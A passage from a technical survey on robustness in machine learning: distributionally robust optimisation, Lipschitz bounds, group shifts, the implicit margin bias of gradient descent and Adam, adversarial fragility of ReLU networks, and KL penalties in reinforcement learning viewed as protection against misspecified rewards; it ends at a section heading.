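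$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[\ell]+r\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\big[\|\nabla_z\ell\|_*^2\big]}+o(r),$$

where $\nabla_z\ell$ is the slope with respect to the example (not the weights), and $o(r)$ is an error that shrinks faster than $r$. The root-mean-square slope replaces the Lipschitz constant. If instead every example may move by up to $r$, the plain average of the slopes takes its place. For the order-1 ball it is the largest slope at any data point.

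For the loss $x^2$ and two data points at 1 and 3, the slopes are 2 and 6. Their root-mean-square is 4.47, so the approximation is $5+4.47r$. The exact worst case is $5+4.47r+r^2$. At $r=0.1$ these are 5.447 and 5.457. At $r=1$ they are 9.47 and 10.47, so the approximation is too low by 1.

So the approximation gives no guarantee without a bound on its error. For the order-2 distance, Liu and colleagues bound the error by $r^2$ times the fastest rate at which the slope can change. Networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, have no finite maximum rate because their slope jumps at kinks.

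Another problem is that a gradient penalty on the loss almost vanishes once a network fits its training data almost perfectly, even though a modest shift may still carry an input across a decision boundary. For squared error, the gradient of the loss at an example is $2(f(x)-y)\nabla f(x)$, which is zero if the prediction is right, however sensitive the network $f$ is. For the logistic loss at a margin of 10, the gradient is about 0.00005 times the gradient of the margin.

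### Choosing the radius

A user who wants to cover only sampling error (the difference between the training set and the population it came from) could choose a ball large enough to contain the true distribution. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues cite a result that the necessary radius shrinks like $N^{-1/(n+1)}$ for $N$ examples with $n$ inputs each. For 784-pixel images, halving the radius would take $2^{785}$ times as much data.

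The worst-case loss over the ball can exceed the true loss even if the ball doesn't contain the true distribution. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) proves that with a radius proportional to $1/\sqrt N$, the worst-case loss is at least the true loss, up to a small remainder, for all candidate models at once. But this result only covers fresh data from the same source. If the source changes, the radius has to be at least as large as the change, and we can't tell from the training data how large that will be.

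A penalty that is not equivalent to the robust objective can give a better guarantee under a shift than solving the robust problem exactly, if the guarantee is for regret instead of loss. Nietert and Kuhn (2026), in *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression*, define a model's regret as its loss on the shifted data minus the lowest loss that any linear model could have achieved there. For regression with $p$ inputs and $m$ outputs, the worst regret of the Wasserstein-robust solution can exceed the best attainable by a factor of order $\sqrt{\min(p,m)}+\sqrt{m/\kappa}$, where $\kappa\ge2$ measures how badly conditioned the problem is. With 100 inputs, 100 outputs and $\kappa=4$, that is about 15, up to a constant. A simple penalty on the largest factor by which the weight matrix can stretch an input attains the best rate, though with a single output the robust solution does too.

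### Lipschitz constants of deep networks

Calculating the Lipschitz bound requires a value for $L$. Cranko and colleagues, citing Scaman and Virmaux, note that computing $L$ for neural networks is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it in time polynomial in the size of the network. According to Kuhn and colleagues, the problem is NP-hard even for some convex losses when each input may move separately.

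A network's Lipschitz constant, the most it can stretch a change in its input, is easy to bound from above. The network applies its layers one after another, so its constant is at most the product of the layers' constants. ReLUs never stretch a change, so the bound is the product of the norms of the weight matrices. Liu and colleagues use a product of this kind.

The product of the layer norms can be much larger than the true Lipschitz constant, because it is computed as if every layer amplified changes as much as it can on the same input. For example, a network can compute $|x|$ as $\text{ReLU}(x)+\text{ReLU}(-x)$. The first layer has norm 1, and the second has norm 2 because it adds two numbers that might both change by 1. The product is therefore 2, but the true constant is 1 because only one of the two ReLUs is ever active. A stack of ten such blocks still computes $|x|$, with a Lipschitz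 constant of 1, but the product is $2^{10}=1024$.

A loose bound is still a valid guarantee. For this network and a loss with Lipschitz constant 1, a radius of 0.1 gives a true rise of at most 0.1, but the guaranteed limit is 102.4. If the loss cannot exceed 1, that guarantee is weaker than the loss's own ceiling. The duality formula doesn't help either, because computing the inner maximum over $z$ again requires finding the worst change to an input. Shafiee and colleagues observe that exact convex reformulations are rare when the loss lacks a suitable piecewise structure.

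Another approach is to keep the product small during training, which loses some accuracy. Liu and colleagues analyse networks whose product stays below a chosen limit. They consider squared error with ten inputs and a target function of smoothness 2 (roughly, two derivatives). Ignoring logarithms, their bound on the error shrinks like $n^{-4/30}$ for sufficiently small shifts, compared with an optimal $n^{-4/14}$ without the constraint or the shifts. At these rates, halving the error would take about 180 times as much data instead of 11 times. These are upper bounds, so the actual loss of accuracy may well be smaller.

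The Lipschitz constant is easier to approximate for kernel methods than for deep networks. For Gaussian and similar kernels, Cranko and colleagues show how to approximate it from slopes at sampled points, with a number of samples that grows with the inverse square of the permitted error. They also generated 100 random Gaussian-kernel classifiers on images of handwritten digits and found that the penalised loss was close to the loss under an approximate attack. This is more convincing than most tests against approximate attacks, because the worst-case loss must lie between the lower bound given by the attack and the upper bound given by the penalised loss. We can't infer much about deep networks from this result, though, because the upper bound is the difficulty there.

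### Reweighting and the spread of the losses

Now suppose that the adversary can't move the data and may only change how much each example counts. Multiply the weight of example $i$ by $1+u_i$. The changes must average zero, so that the weights still sum to one, and no weight may become negative. The $\chi^2$ ball, the most convenient f-divergence ball, limits the average of $u_i^2$ to $r$. (This $r$ limits a squared quantity, so its square root appears below.)

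The average loss rises by the average of $u_i\ell_i$. Since the $u_i$ average zero, subtracting the mean loss $\bar\ell$ from every $\ell_i$ makes no difference, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\frac1n\sum_i u_i(\ell_i-\bar\ell)\;\le\;\sqrt r\;\text{sd}(\ell),$$

where $\text{sd}(\ell)$ is the standard deviation of the losses. The worst case is therefore at most the mean loss plus $\sqrt r$ standard deviations. The adversary reaches this bound by making $u_i$ proportional to $\ell_i-\bar\ell$, provided that no weight turns negative.

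With losses of 0, 0, 0 and 4, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.73. At $r=0.12$, the adversary cuts the weight of each easy example by a fifth and raises the weight of the hard one by 60%. The average loss becomes 1.6, which matches the formula exactly. At $r=3$, the hard example has all the weight and the average is 4. For larger $r$, the average stays at 4 but the penalty keeps growing.

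Kuhn and colleagues prove that many other divergences, including the KL divergence, give the same term to leading order for small $r$ and bounded losses, up to a constant factor. Some robust methods for training language models on human preferences put a ball of this kind around the preference data. Kuhn and colleagues also point out that a practical advantage of the robust form is that the worst case over reweightings stays convex when the loss is convex. Minimising a mean plus a variance penalty can be NP-hard even for a convex loss, because the penalty also rises when some examples have unusually low loss.

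### When there is nothing left to reweight

If an interpolating network's largest training loss is 0.001, every reweighting of the training examples has an average loss of at most 0.001. The standard deviation of the losses is close to zero, so the variance penalty is too, and the robust objective is nearly minimised. This guarantee doesn't cover a shift towards new examples of a rare kind, on which the network may do badly.

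Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, encountered this with real networks. Their adversary chooses among groups named in advance, so the robust objective is the average loss of the worst group. In the Waterbirds dataset, which they built by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds, 95% of the waterbirds in training appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A second task was to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs, where blond men made up 1,387 of about 163,000 training images. A third was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, where negation words are a tempting but unreliable clue.

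They compared ordinary training with group-robust training under several settings. The table gives accuracy on the worst group of the test data, in per cent:

| Training | Waterbirds | Blond hair | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, usual settings | 60 | 41 | 66 |
| Group-robust, usual settings | 77 | 41 | 66 |
| Ordinary, strong $\ell_2$ penalty | 21 | 38 | – |
| Group-robust, strong $\ell_2$ penalty | 85 | 87 | – |
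| Ordinary, stopped early | 7 | 25 | 66 |
| Group-robust, stopped early | 86 | 88 | 78 |

Under the usual settings, the networks reached nearly 100% training accuracy even on the smallest group, and the robust objective made no real difference on two of the three tasks. On the third, Waterbirds, it produced a gain of 17 points. Perhaps the reweighting early in training, while the groups' losses still differed, had a lasting effect.

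The strong penalty matters because it prevents a perfect fit. The network must then trade one group's loss against another's, and the objective determines which group ends up with the higher loss. With ordinary training it is the small group, which is why the same penalty without the robust objective lowered worst-group accuracy from 60% to 21% on Waterbirds. So neither the penalty nor the robust objective was enough by itself, at least on the blond-hair task.

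*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) gives a theoretical account. ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary training on the average loss. In a linear model with squared error, giving an example more weight makes gradient descent take longer steps along its input but adds no new direction. Training from zero therefore still ends at the smallest-norm perfect fit, whatever the weights, as long as they converge to positive values. The paper extends the result to very wide networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. It also shows that a small penalty doesn't help if the model can still fit nearly all the training data, which agrees with the experiments.

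Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attribute this failure to the loss function, not the size of the network. The usual classification loss falls off like $e^{-m}$ for a large margin $m$. Multiplying it by 10 has the same effect as lowering the margin by 2.3, and this offset becomes negligible as training pushes all margins towards infinity. If the loss falls off like $1/m$ instead, an example with ten times the weight needs ten times the margin to reach the same weighted loss, and that ratio stays the same as margins grow. In their experiments, reweighting a slower-falling loss like this beat reweighting the standard loss by up to nine percentage points.

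In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks in the ordinary way and then refitted only the last layer on a small held-out set with equal numbers from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose to about 93% on Waterbirds and 88% on blond-hair classification. The network had not already fitted the held-out examples, so their losses still carried information about which features fail in which group. Like the group-robust objective, this method requires the groups to be labelled beforehand, and it gives no bound for shifts that don't follow those group divisions.

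## Gradient descent without a penalty: linear classifiers and ReLU networks

Once a classifier fits all its training data, its robustness depends on which of the many perfect fits training reaches. Researchers have described training as biased towards, among other things, flat minima, a small KL change from the starting model, and large margins. The most precise result is for margins. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that if a linear classifier can separate the data, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges in direction to the maximum-margin solution, which is that of a support vector machine, even though the loss contains no penalty.

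### Why the margin grows

The logistic loss is never exactly zero, so gradient descent keeps lengthening the weights forever. Only their direction affects the predictions. Soudry and colleagues show that after $t$ steps

$$w(t)=\hat w\ln t+\rho(t),\qquad \hat w=\arg\min_w\|w\|_2^2\;\text{ subject to }\;y_i\,w\cdot x_i\ge1\text{ for all }i,$$

where the remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets and otherwise grows no faster than $\ln\ln t$.

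This happens because the loss has an exponential tail. Each example's contribution to the gradient scales as about $e^{-\text{margin}}$, so an example with margin 20 contributes about 22,000 times less than one with margin 10. Eventually only the examples nearest the boundary matter, and the weights become a sum of those examples with positive coefficients. The same condition identifies the support vector machine solution.

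Here implicit regularisation gives a robustness guarantee. Every training point keeps its label within a radius equal to the smallest margin divided by $\|w\|_2$. As training continues, this radius tends to the largest that any linear classifier of this form can have.

Getting there takes a long time. The loss falls like $1/t$, but the gap between the current radius and the best one can shrink as slowly as $1/\ln t$. Take two training points, $(2,1)$ with label $+1$ and $(-2,-1)$ with label $-1$, and start from the weights $(1,-2)$. Under gradient flow, the idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and with the exponential loss $e^{-\text{margin}}$, the weights at time $t$ are

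$$(1,-2)+\tfrac15\ln(1+5t)\,(2,1).$$

The radius is 1.93 at $t=10^3$, 2.13 at $t=10^6$ and 2.18 at $t=10^9$, while the best possible is 2.24. The loss is already 0.0000002 at $t=10^6$. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why continuing to train long after the training error reaches zero can be useful. The radius of the current weights is easy to calculate at any step, though, so getting a certificate doesn't require waiting for the limit.

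Their theorem covers classifiers without an intercept. A user can add one by giving every input an extra coordinate equal to 1, but then gradient descent minimises $\|w\|^2+b^2$, and the $b^2$ term pulls the boundary towards the origin. Suppose the input 10 has label $+1$ and the input $-1$ has label $-1$. The widest margin puts the boundary at 4.5, with a radius of 5.5. Gradient descent tends to $w=0.5$ and $b=-0.5$, which puts the boundary at 1, with a radius of 2.

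### The guarantee holds for one norm

For the training points $\pm(2,1)$, gradient descent finds weights along $(2,1)$. The table shows how large a shift the classifier can withstand under three measures of size.

| Direction of the weights | Total length ($\ell_2$) | Each input separately ($\ell_\infty$) | Sum of the moves ($\ell_1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(2,1)$, from gradient descent | **2.24** | 1.67 | 2.5 |
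| $(1,0)$, from coordinate descent | 2 | **2** | 2 |
| $(1,1)$, from sign descent | 2.12 | 1.5 | **3** |

Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the steepest slope at each step. Sign descent changes every weight by the same amount, using only the sign of each slope. Each optimiser gives the best radius in one column, consistent with the theorem of Faghri and colleagues.

With more inputs, the differences can be much larger. Suppose one input has the value 10 and a hundred others have the value 1, with the signs reversed for the other class. Gradient descent learns a classifier that uses all 101 inputs, and an adversary can change its label by shifting each input by 1.82. A classifier that uses just the input with value 10 withstands shifts of up to 10.

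The term "$\ell_\infty$" refers to different things in papers on optimisation and papers on attacks. Optimisation papers often say that sign descent maximises the "$\ell_\infty$ margin", meaning the margin divided by the largest absolute weight. By duality, this protects against shifts whose absolute values have a limited sum. Papers on attacks use "$\ell_\infty$ perturbations" to mean shifts limited separately for each input, and sign descent gives the worst radius in the table against these.

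Adam, the optimiser used to train most large language models, divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients, so it often behaves like sign descent. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) shows that this depends on the batch size. Adam favours the same margin as sign descent when each step uses the full dataset, but with one example per step it provably reaches the Euclidean maximum margin on some datasets constructed in the paper. Batch size can therefore change which type of adversary even a linear classifier resists best.

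### Adversarial training keeps the optimiser's preference

It would be natural to expect adversarial training to settle the matter, since the user then states the uncertainty set. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* shows that the optimiser still matters. Suppose the adversary's shifts are limited in some norm, and the optimiser is steepest descent with respect to an $\ell_r$ norm (gradient descent is the case $r=2$). If some linear classifier withstands all the allowed shifts, training tends to the direction that solves

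$$\min_w\;\|w\|_r+\lambda\|w\|_*\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,w\cdot x_i\ge1\text{ for all }i,$$

where $\|w\|_*$ is the dual norm for the adversary's shifts and $\lambda$ grows with their size $\varepsilon$. The optimiser contributes one penalty and the adversary the other.

For the points $\pm(2,1)$ and an adversary who moves each input by up to $\varepsilon$, gradient descent converges to the direction $(2-\varepsilon,\,1-\varepsilon)$ when $\varepsilon$ is below 1. At $\varepsilon=0.5$ this direction is $(3,1)$, with a radius of 1.75, compared with 1.67 without adversarial training. The weights reach $(1,0)$ and the best radius of 2 only at $\varepsilon=1$. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) proves convergence to such a direction, which depends on the attack radius, for any constant step size. Earlier proofs needed extremely small steps.

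All these solutions withstand shifts of $\varepsilon$ on the training points, so the differences show up on new data. When the adversary moves each input separately, the bound in *The Price of Implicit Bias* on the error of a Euclidean solution contains a term proportional to $\varepsilon\sqrt{kd}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $k$ the number that really determine the label. For an $\ell_1$ solution the term is proportional to $\varepsilon k$. With 4 relevant inputs out of 512, that is $45\varepsilon$ against $4\varepsilon$. (An $\ell_1$ preference isn't always better. If every input matters a little but most are zero in any one example, the bounds favour the Euclidean solution.)

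Simulations agreed with this account. When all 512 inputs mattered, gradient descent and coordinate descent generalised about equally well in ordinary training. In adversarial training with few examples, their generalisation gaps (training accuracy minus test accuracy) differed by more than 20 percentage points. But at the largest $\varepsilon$ that any linear classifier can withstand, every optimiser in this family reaches the same solution.

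Architecture can change the preference as well. A diagonal linear network writes each weight as $w_i=u_i^2-v_i^2$ and trains $u$ and $v$. It can represent the same functions as an ordinary linear classifier, but a preference for short $u$ and $v$ becomes a preference for a small sum of absolute weights. For example, the smallest $u_i$ and $v_i$ that produce a weight of 9 are $u_i=3$ and $v_i=0$, with a squared length of 9. In the simulations, this network trained by gradient descent withstood separate shifts to new inputs much better than the plain linear model trained the same way. The proof shows only that training reaches a point satisfying the first-order conditions for the smallest sum, which may not be the minimum.

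For nonlinear networks the paper relies on experiments, and the ranking of optimisers found for linear classifiers does not carry over. Networks with one hidden layer were trained to tell handwritten 2s from 7s when each pixel could change by 0.2. Sign descent gave robust test accuracy about 4 percentage points higher than gradient descent, although both reached 100% robust accuracy in training. Gradient descent did better in convolutional networks. We therefore can't predict from the optimiser alone whether its preference will help or hurt robustness in a new architecture.

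### Wide margins and fragile ReLU networks

For a linear classifier, a large margin relative to the weights means a large distance in input space. In a ReLU network this link breaks. The relevant theorem, due to Lyu and Li and to Ji and Telgarsky, covers homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of it. Once gradient flow classifies every training point correctly, the direction of the weights $\theta$ tends to a KKT point (one that satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum) of

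$$\min_\theta\;\tfrac12\|\theta\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f(x_i;\theta)\ge1\text{ for all }i.$$

This is the support vector machine problem, except that $\theta$ now contains the weights and biases of every layer, so a $\theta$ with small norm does not necessarily put the decision boundary far from the training points.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, illustrate this with $d$ training points along the $d$ coordinate axes, each of length $\sqrt d$, half of them labelled $+1$ and half $-1$. Let $d=10{,}000$, so that each point has length 100, and give the network one neuron per point. It is possible to write down two such networks that output exactly $+1$ or $-1$ on every training point:

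| | With biases | Without biases |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of neuron $j$ | $2x_j/d$ | $x_j/d$ |
| Bias of each neuron | $-1$ | 0 |
| Squared length of all weights and biases | 20,004 | 10,001 |
| Shift that flips a training point | at least 50 | 2.83 is enough |

The negative bias keeps a neuron switched off unless the input is close to the neuron's own training point. Without it, every training point sits exactly on the threshold of the other 9,999 neurons. An adversary can then move the input slightly towards all 5,000 points of the opposite class at once. Each of their neurons contributes only 0.0004, but the total is 2, which turns an output of $+1$ into $-1$. The maximum-margin problem minimises the length of $\theta$, and biases add to that length, so the fragile network without biases is the better solution to that problem.

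Their theorem shows that this is more than a contrived comparison. It assumes a two-layer ReLU network of any width, inputs of length $\sqrt d$, and at least a fixed share $c$ of examples with each label. The inputs must also be nearly orthogonal: if $p$ is the largest absolute inner product between two of them, the number of examples $m$ may be at most $(d+1)/(3(p+1))$. With $d=10{,}000$ and exactly orthogonal inputs, that allows 3,333 examples. Under these assumptions, every KKT point can be fooled on every training example by the same vector

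$$z=\eta\sum_i y_i x_i,\qquad \|z\|=O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d}{c^2m}}\right),$$

subtracted from positive examples and added to negative ones. If $m$ is proportional to $d$ and the inner products stay bounded, the size of $z$ does not grow with $d$ at all. For random inputs and about $\sqrt d/\ln d$ examples, it grows roughly like $d^{1/4}$. Yet a network that withstands shifts proportional to $\sqrt d$ exists in both cases.

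The proof considers moving a positive example $x_i$ to $x_i-z$. Vardi and colleagues show that every training point has a margin of exactly 1, so the output at $x_i$ is 1. By the KKT conditions, each neuron's weights are a combination of training inputs. For neurons that raise the output, positive examples enter this combination with plus signs and negative examples with minus signs. The signs are reversed for neurons that lower the output. Since the inputs are nearly orthogonal, subtracting $z$ never increases the input to a neuron that raises the output, and always increases the input to one that lowers it.

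A neuron that lowers the output might be switched off at $x_i$, and then a small increase in its input has no effect. The proof therefore splits the move in two. The KKT conditions limit how far below its threshold such a neuron can be, and the first part of the move is just long enough to bring all of these neurons up to their thresholds. The second part raises their combined output by at least 2, so the network's output at $x_i-z$ is at most $-1$. A short move is enough because these neurons must have substantial weights to give the negative examples a margin of 1.

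The effect also appeared in experiments that exceeded the restrictive limit on the number of examples. Vardi and colleagues trained networks on up to $d^{1.5}$ random points, for $d$ between 100 and 1,000. At least 92% of the points ended with margins within 10% of the smallest, and the same shift, much shorter than $\sqrt d$, changed the label of every one of those points. Widening the network from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

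### Accurate on new data, and still fragile

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) show in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* that a trained network can be accurate on new data and still fragile, so its fragility is not a symptom of overfitting. Their inputs come from $k$ clusters with nearly orthogonal centres of length $\sqrt d$. Each cluster has one label, and the noise around its centre has standard deviation $\sigma\le1$ in every coordinate. With at least $k\ln^2d$ training examples, every KKT point classifies nearly all new inputs correctly, however wide the network is. But a shift of size $O(\sqrt{d/(c^2k)})$ changes the network's label for nearly all of them, where $c$ is now the smaller class's share of the clusters. They also construct a two-layer network that is just as accurate and withstands shifts of up to $\sqrt d/8$.

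Frei and colleagues point out that when the clusters are tight, giving a new input the label of its nearest training example is accurate and withstands shifts proportional to $\sqrt d$, so the networks' vulnerability is not inherent in the data. Keeping the network secret offers little protection, since the harmful shift depends only on the cluster centres and labels and works on every network that gradient flow might reach.

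These results concern very high dimensions. For $\sigma=1$, the inequality that limits the number of clusters allows two orthogonal clusters only when the input has at least about 1.4 million dimensions. For $\sigma=1/\sqrt d$, it allows 26 clusters in 10,000 dimensions.

In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) train the first layer of a two-layer ReLU network by gradient descent from very small starting weights, on clusters with exactly orthogonal centres. After a finite number of steps, every neuron whose output counts towards the positive class points along the average of all the positive centres, and likewise for the negative class, so the network in effect has only two neurons.

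Averaging is enough for accuracy and bad for robustness. Take four clusters centred at distance 1 along four axes, the first two positive and the last two negative. A network that averages computes

$$\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\text{ReLU}(x_3+x_4),$$

which is 1 at the first centre, $(1,0,0,0)$. Lowering $x_1$ and $x_2$ by 0.25 and raising $x_3$ and $x_4$ by 0.25 makes it zero, and this shift has length 0.5. With $K$ such clusters the critical length is $1/\sqrt K$, because the adversary can spread a small shift over $K$ directions and the network adds up the effects. With 100 clusters it is 0.1, although the nearest cluster of the other class is 1.41 away.

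The formal conditions are again demanding, since $d$ must grow at least as fast as $k^{10}$ and the number of examples at least as fast as $k^7$. Li and colleagues nevertheless found the same averaging in simulations with 10 clusters, 3,072 dimensions and 1,000 examples. They also merged ten kinds of object in small colour photographs into two classes, and found the averaging in the last two layers of a classifier, which took features from a deep network as input.

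### Finer labels and a different activation

If averaging causes the fragility, a training signal that separates the clusters should help, and Li and colleagues prove that it does in their setting. They train the network to predict which cluster an input belongs to, then subtract the total probability of the negative clusters from that of the positive ones. Each neuron aligns with a single cluster centre, and the two-class classifier withstands shifts proportional to $\sqrt d$, which is the best possible up to a constant.

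A network can fit the $k$ finer labels without being robust. Li and colleagues construct one that predicts the clusters correctly, with almost no loss, but still fails at a radius of order $\sqrt{d/k}$. So the robustness comes from gradient descent's bias towards certain networks among those that fit the finer labels. The same kind of bias harms robustness when there are only two labels.

They also trained ResNet18 image classifiers from scratch on two binary tasks, separating odd from even digits and separating photographs whose original classes had been merged into two. Networks trained on the ten original labels were more accurate under attack than networks trained on only two. The attack was approximate, so these tests don't guarantee robustness. The method also requires knowing the relevant subclasses beforehand, much as distributionally robust training requires group labels.

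Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, keep the two labels and change the activation. In place of $\text{ReLU}(w\cdot x)$, a neuron computes

$$\frac{\text{ReLU}(w\cdot x)^p}{\|w\|^{p-1}}.$$

For an input of length 1, this is the ordinary ReLU output multiplied by $\cos^{p-1}$ of the angle between the input and the weights. With $p=3$, a neuron whose weights have a cosine of 0.1 with the input produces a hundredth of its ordinary ReLU output, so an adversary gains much less from slightly changing the outputs of many neurons at once.

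The new activation also changes what gradient flow learns. When training starts from tiny weights, the neurons first rotate and only later grow. Suppose a neuron points along $(0.8,0.6)$, between two positive centres at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. With $p=1$, both centres pull equally, and the neuron turns towards their average. With $p=3$, each pull is proportional to the squared cosine, so the pulls are in the ratio 0.64 to 0.36. The combined pull points closer to the first centre than the neuron does, so the neuron turns towards that centre. With $p=2$, the pulls would be proportional to 0.8 and 0.6 and the neuron would not turn, which fits the paper's results on alignment starting at $p=3$.

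For low noise, Min and Vidal prove that a classifier with one neuron per cluster and $p\ge2$ has a critical radius of about 0.71, half the distance between two centres, regardless of the number of clusters. Both conditions are needed. In the example of Vardi and colleagues, the network without biases has a separate neuron for each point but is fragile because its neurons respond in full to tiny shifts. A negative bias, a higher power $p$ or, in the work on finer labels, converting outputs into probabilities can suppress those responses.

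In 2024, the claim that training reaches such a classifier was still a conjecture, supported by a partial analysis and simulations with ten clusters. According to *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026), Min and Vidal proved in 2025 that gradient flow finds robust classifiers of this kind on clustered data. In experiments on odd and even digits, networks with larger $p$ were also more robust to attacks on the pixels, and slightly more accurate on unaltered images. However, their neurons did not learn individual digits, so the theory only partly explains that improvement.

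Even when gradient descent favours the most robust network, it may take very long to reach it. Smorodinsky and colleagues study two ReLU neurons and two training points, at $-1$ and $1$, where the best boundary is at 0 and the best radius is 1. They prove that gradient descent tends to this boundary, but that for almost all starting weights the shortfall in the radius shrinks only like $1/\ln t$. They call this prohibitively slow, though how much it matters depends on the precision needed. With starting weights of 2.5 and $-0.5$, no initial biases and a step size of 0.05, their update rules give a radius that starts at 1, drops to about 0.83 within about 500 steps, and recovers to 0.92 after a million. Reaching 0.99 would take around $10^{44}$ steps.

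### Depth, Adam and transformers

The theorem about KKT points holds for any number of layers, provided the network is homogeneous and trained by gradient flow. Large networks are usually trained with Adam, for which the result is different. *Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) analyses Adam with a learning rate proportional to $t^\alpha$ on homogeneous networks of depth $L$. If the learning rate decays fast enough, with $\alpha<1/L-1$, the weights tend to a KKT point for the margin divided by the largest absolute weight. This matches the result for sign descent.

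For $\alpha>1/L-1/2$, which includes a constant learning rate in any network with more than two layers, no such description exists. Gronich and Vardi prove that for deep linear networks no convex penalty, including any squared norm, accounts for the solutions that Adam reaches on all datasets and from all starting weights. Because Adam uses a running average of squared gradients to set its step sizes, the relative step sizes of different weights settle in this regime at values that depend on the history of the run. Each run then maximises a Euclidean margin whose weighting is unknown until the run is under way. A user therefore can't determine the uncertainty set in advance from the choice of optimiser, although they can for gradient descent on a linear classifier.

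This needn't make Adam less robust in practice. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) finds that stochastic gradient descent tends to rely on the simplest features that predict the label, while Adam learns a richer set. Adam had better worst-group accuracy on four benchmarks, including the waterbirds and the celebrity photographs. These benchmarks measure accuracy on groups of natural examples, not robustness to an adversary who alters inputs.

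Maximum-margin results also exist for simplified versions of the transformer, the architecture of language models. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) proves that the attention layer first learns to separate the classes, and the linear layer on top then converges to the maximum-margin separator of the attention layer's outputs. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), the attention weights themselves align with a maximum-margin solution, so attention concentrates more and more sharply on the matching item. *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification* (2025) applies the theorem of Soudry and colleagues directly to a transformer whose output is linear in its trained weights.

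In each case the margin is a property of the trained weights or of an internal representation. A guarantee about prompts would also require a bound on how far a change in the prompt can move that representation, and changing one word may move it far. A guarantee is easier to obtain when the adversary is specified. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) considers a simplified transformer that reads labelled examples in its prompt and forms a linear classifier $\theta$ from them. If an adversary may shift the final input by a distance of up to $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, the worst-case margin is $y\,\theta\cdot x-\varepsilon\sqrt d\,\|\theta\|_2$, which has the same dual-norm penalty as linear classification. For this objective, the paper proves that gradient flow on the last layer approaches the best attainable robust error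 as the training data grow.

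## Entropy and KL penalties in reinforcement learning: robustness to wrong rewards

In the cases so far, the adversary altered inputs or training data. In reinforcement learning, the goal itself is often the part most likely to be wrong. An agent chooses among actions, and each earns a reward, a number that scores it. Training adjusts the agent's policy $\pi$, the probability it gives to each action, to raise the average reward. For a language model, an action can be a whole answer, and the reward often comes from a second model that predicts human preferences, sometimes incorrectly. We can prepare for such mistakes by imagining an adversary who alters the reward.

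Many training methods also penalise the policy for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_0$. For a single decision, the KL-penalised objective is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a)-\tau D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $r(a)$ is the reward for action $a$ and $\tau$ is the penalty weight. Maximum-entropy methods instead add a bonus of $\tau$ times the policy's entropy, $-\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\pi(a)$, which is largest when all actions are equally likely. If $\pi_0$ is uniform over $n$ actions, the two objectives differ only by the constant $\tau\ln n$, so they have the same best policy. (The constant later turns out to be the source of a disagreement.)

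### The adversary inside the penalty

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, derive the equivalence from convex conjugates. A conjugate rewrites a convex function as the upper edge of a family of straight lines. For the KL penalty this gives

$$\tau D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\max_{\Delta r}\Big\{\sum_a\pi(a)\Delta r(a)-\tau\Big(\sum_a\pi_0(a)e^{\Delta r(a)/\tau}-1\Big)\Big\}.$$

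We can check this by setting the derivative with respect to each $\Delta r(a)$ to zero, which gives the maximum at $\Delta r(a)=\tau\ln(\pi(a)/\pi_0(a))$. At this point the last bracket is zero, because the probabilities $\pi(a)$ add up to 1, and the first sum is $\tau D$.

Subtracting this maximum from the expected reward turns it into a minimum:

$$J(\pi)=\min_{\Delta r}\Big\{\sum_a\pi(a)\big(r(a)-\Delta r(a)\big)+\tau\Big(\sum_a\pi_0(a)e^{\Delta r(a)/\tau}-1\Big)\Big\}.$$

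Now $\Delta r(a)$ is the amount an adversary subtracts from the reward for action $a$, with negative amounts meaning increases. The second term is a cost that the adversary pays for its changes. To get an uncertainty set, replace the cost with a limit:

$$\sum_a\pi_0(a)\,e^{\Delta r(a)/\tau}\le1.$$

Within this limit the cost is at most zero, so the expected altered reward is at least $J(\pi)$. The minimising $\Delta r$ reaches the limit, where the cost is zero, so its expected altered reward equals $J(\pi)$. The penalised value is therefore the worst expected reward over the set. This holds for every policy with the same set, so the policy with the best penalised value is also the most robust.

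If the adversary raises all the other rewards without limit, the amount by which it can lower one action's reward approaches $\tau\ln(1/\pi_0(a))$. This limit is $0.69\tau$ for an action with reference probability one half, and $6.9\tau$ for one with probability one in a thousand. The average of $\Delta r$ under the reference policy can't be positive, so the reference policy's expected reward never falls, and the adversary can lower one reward only by raising another.

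### Two actions

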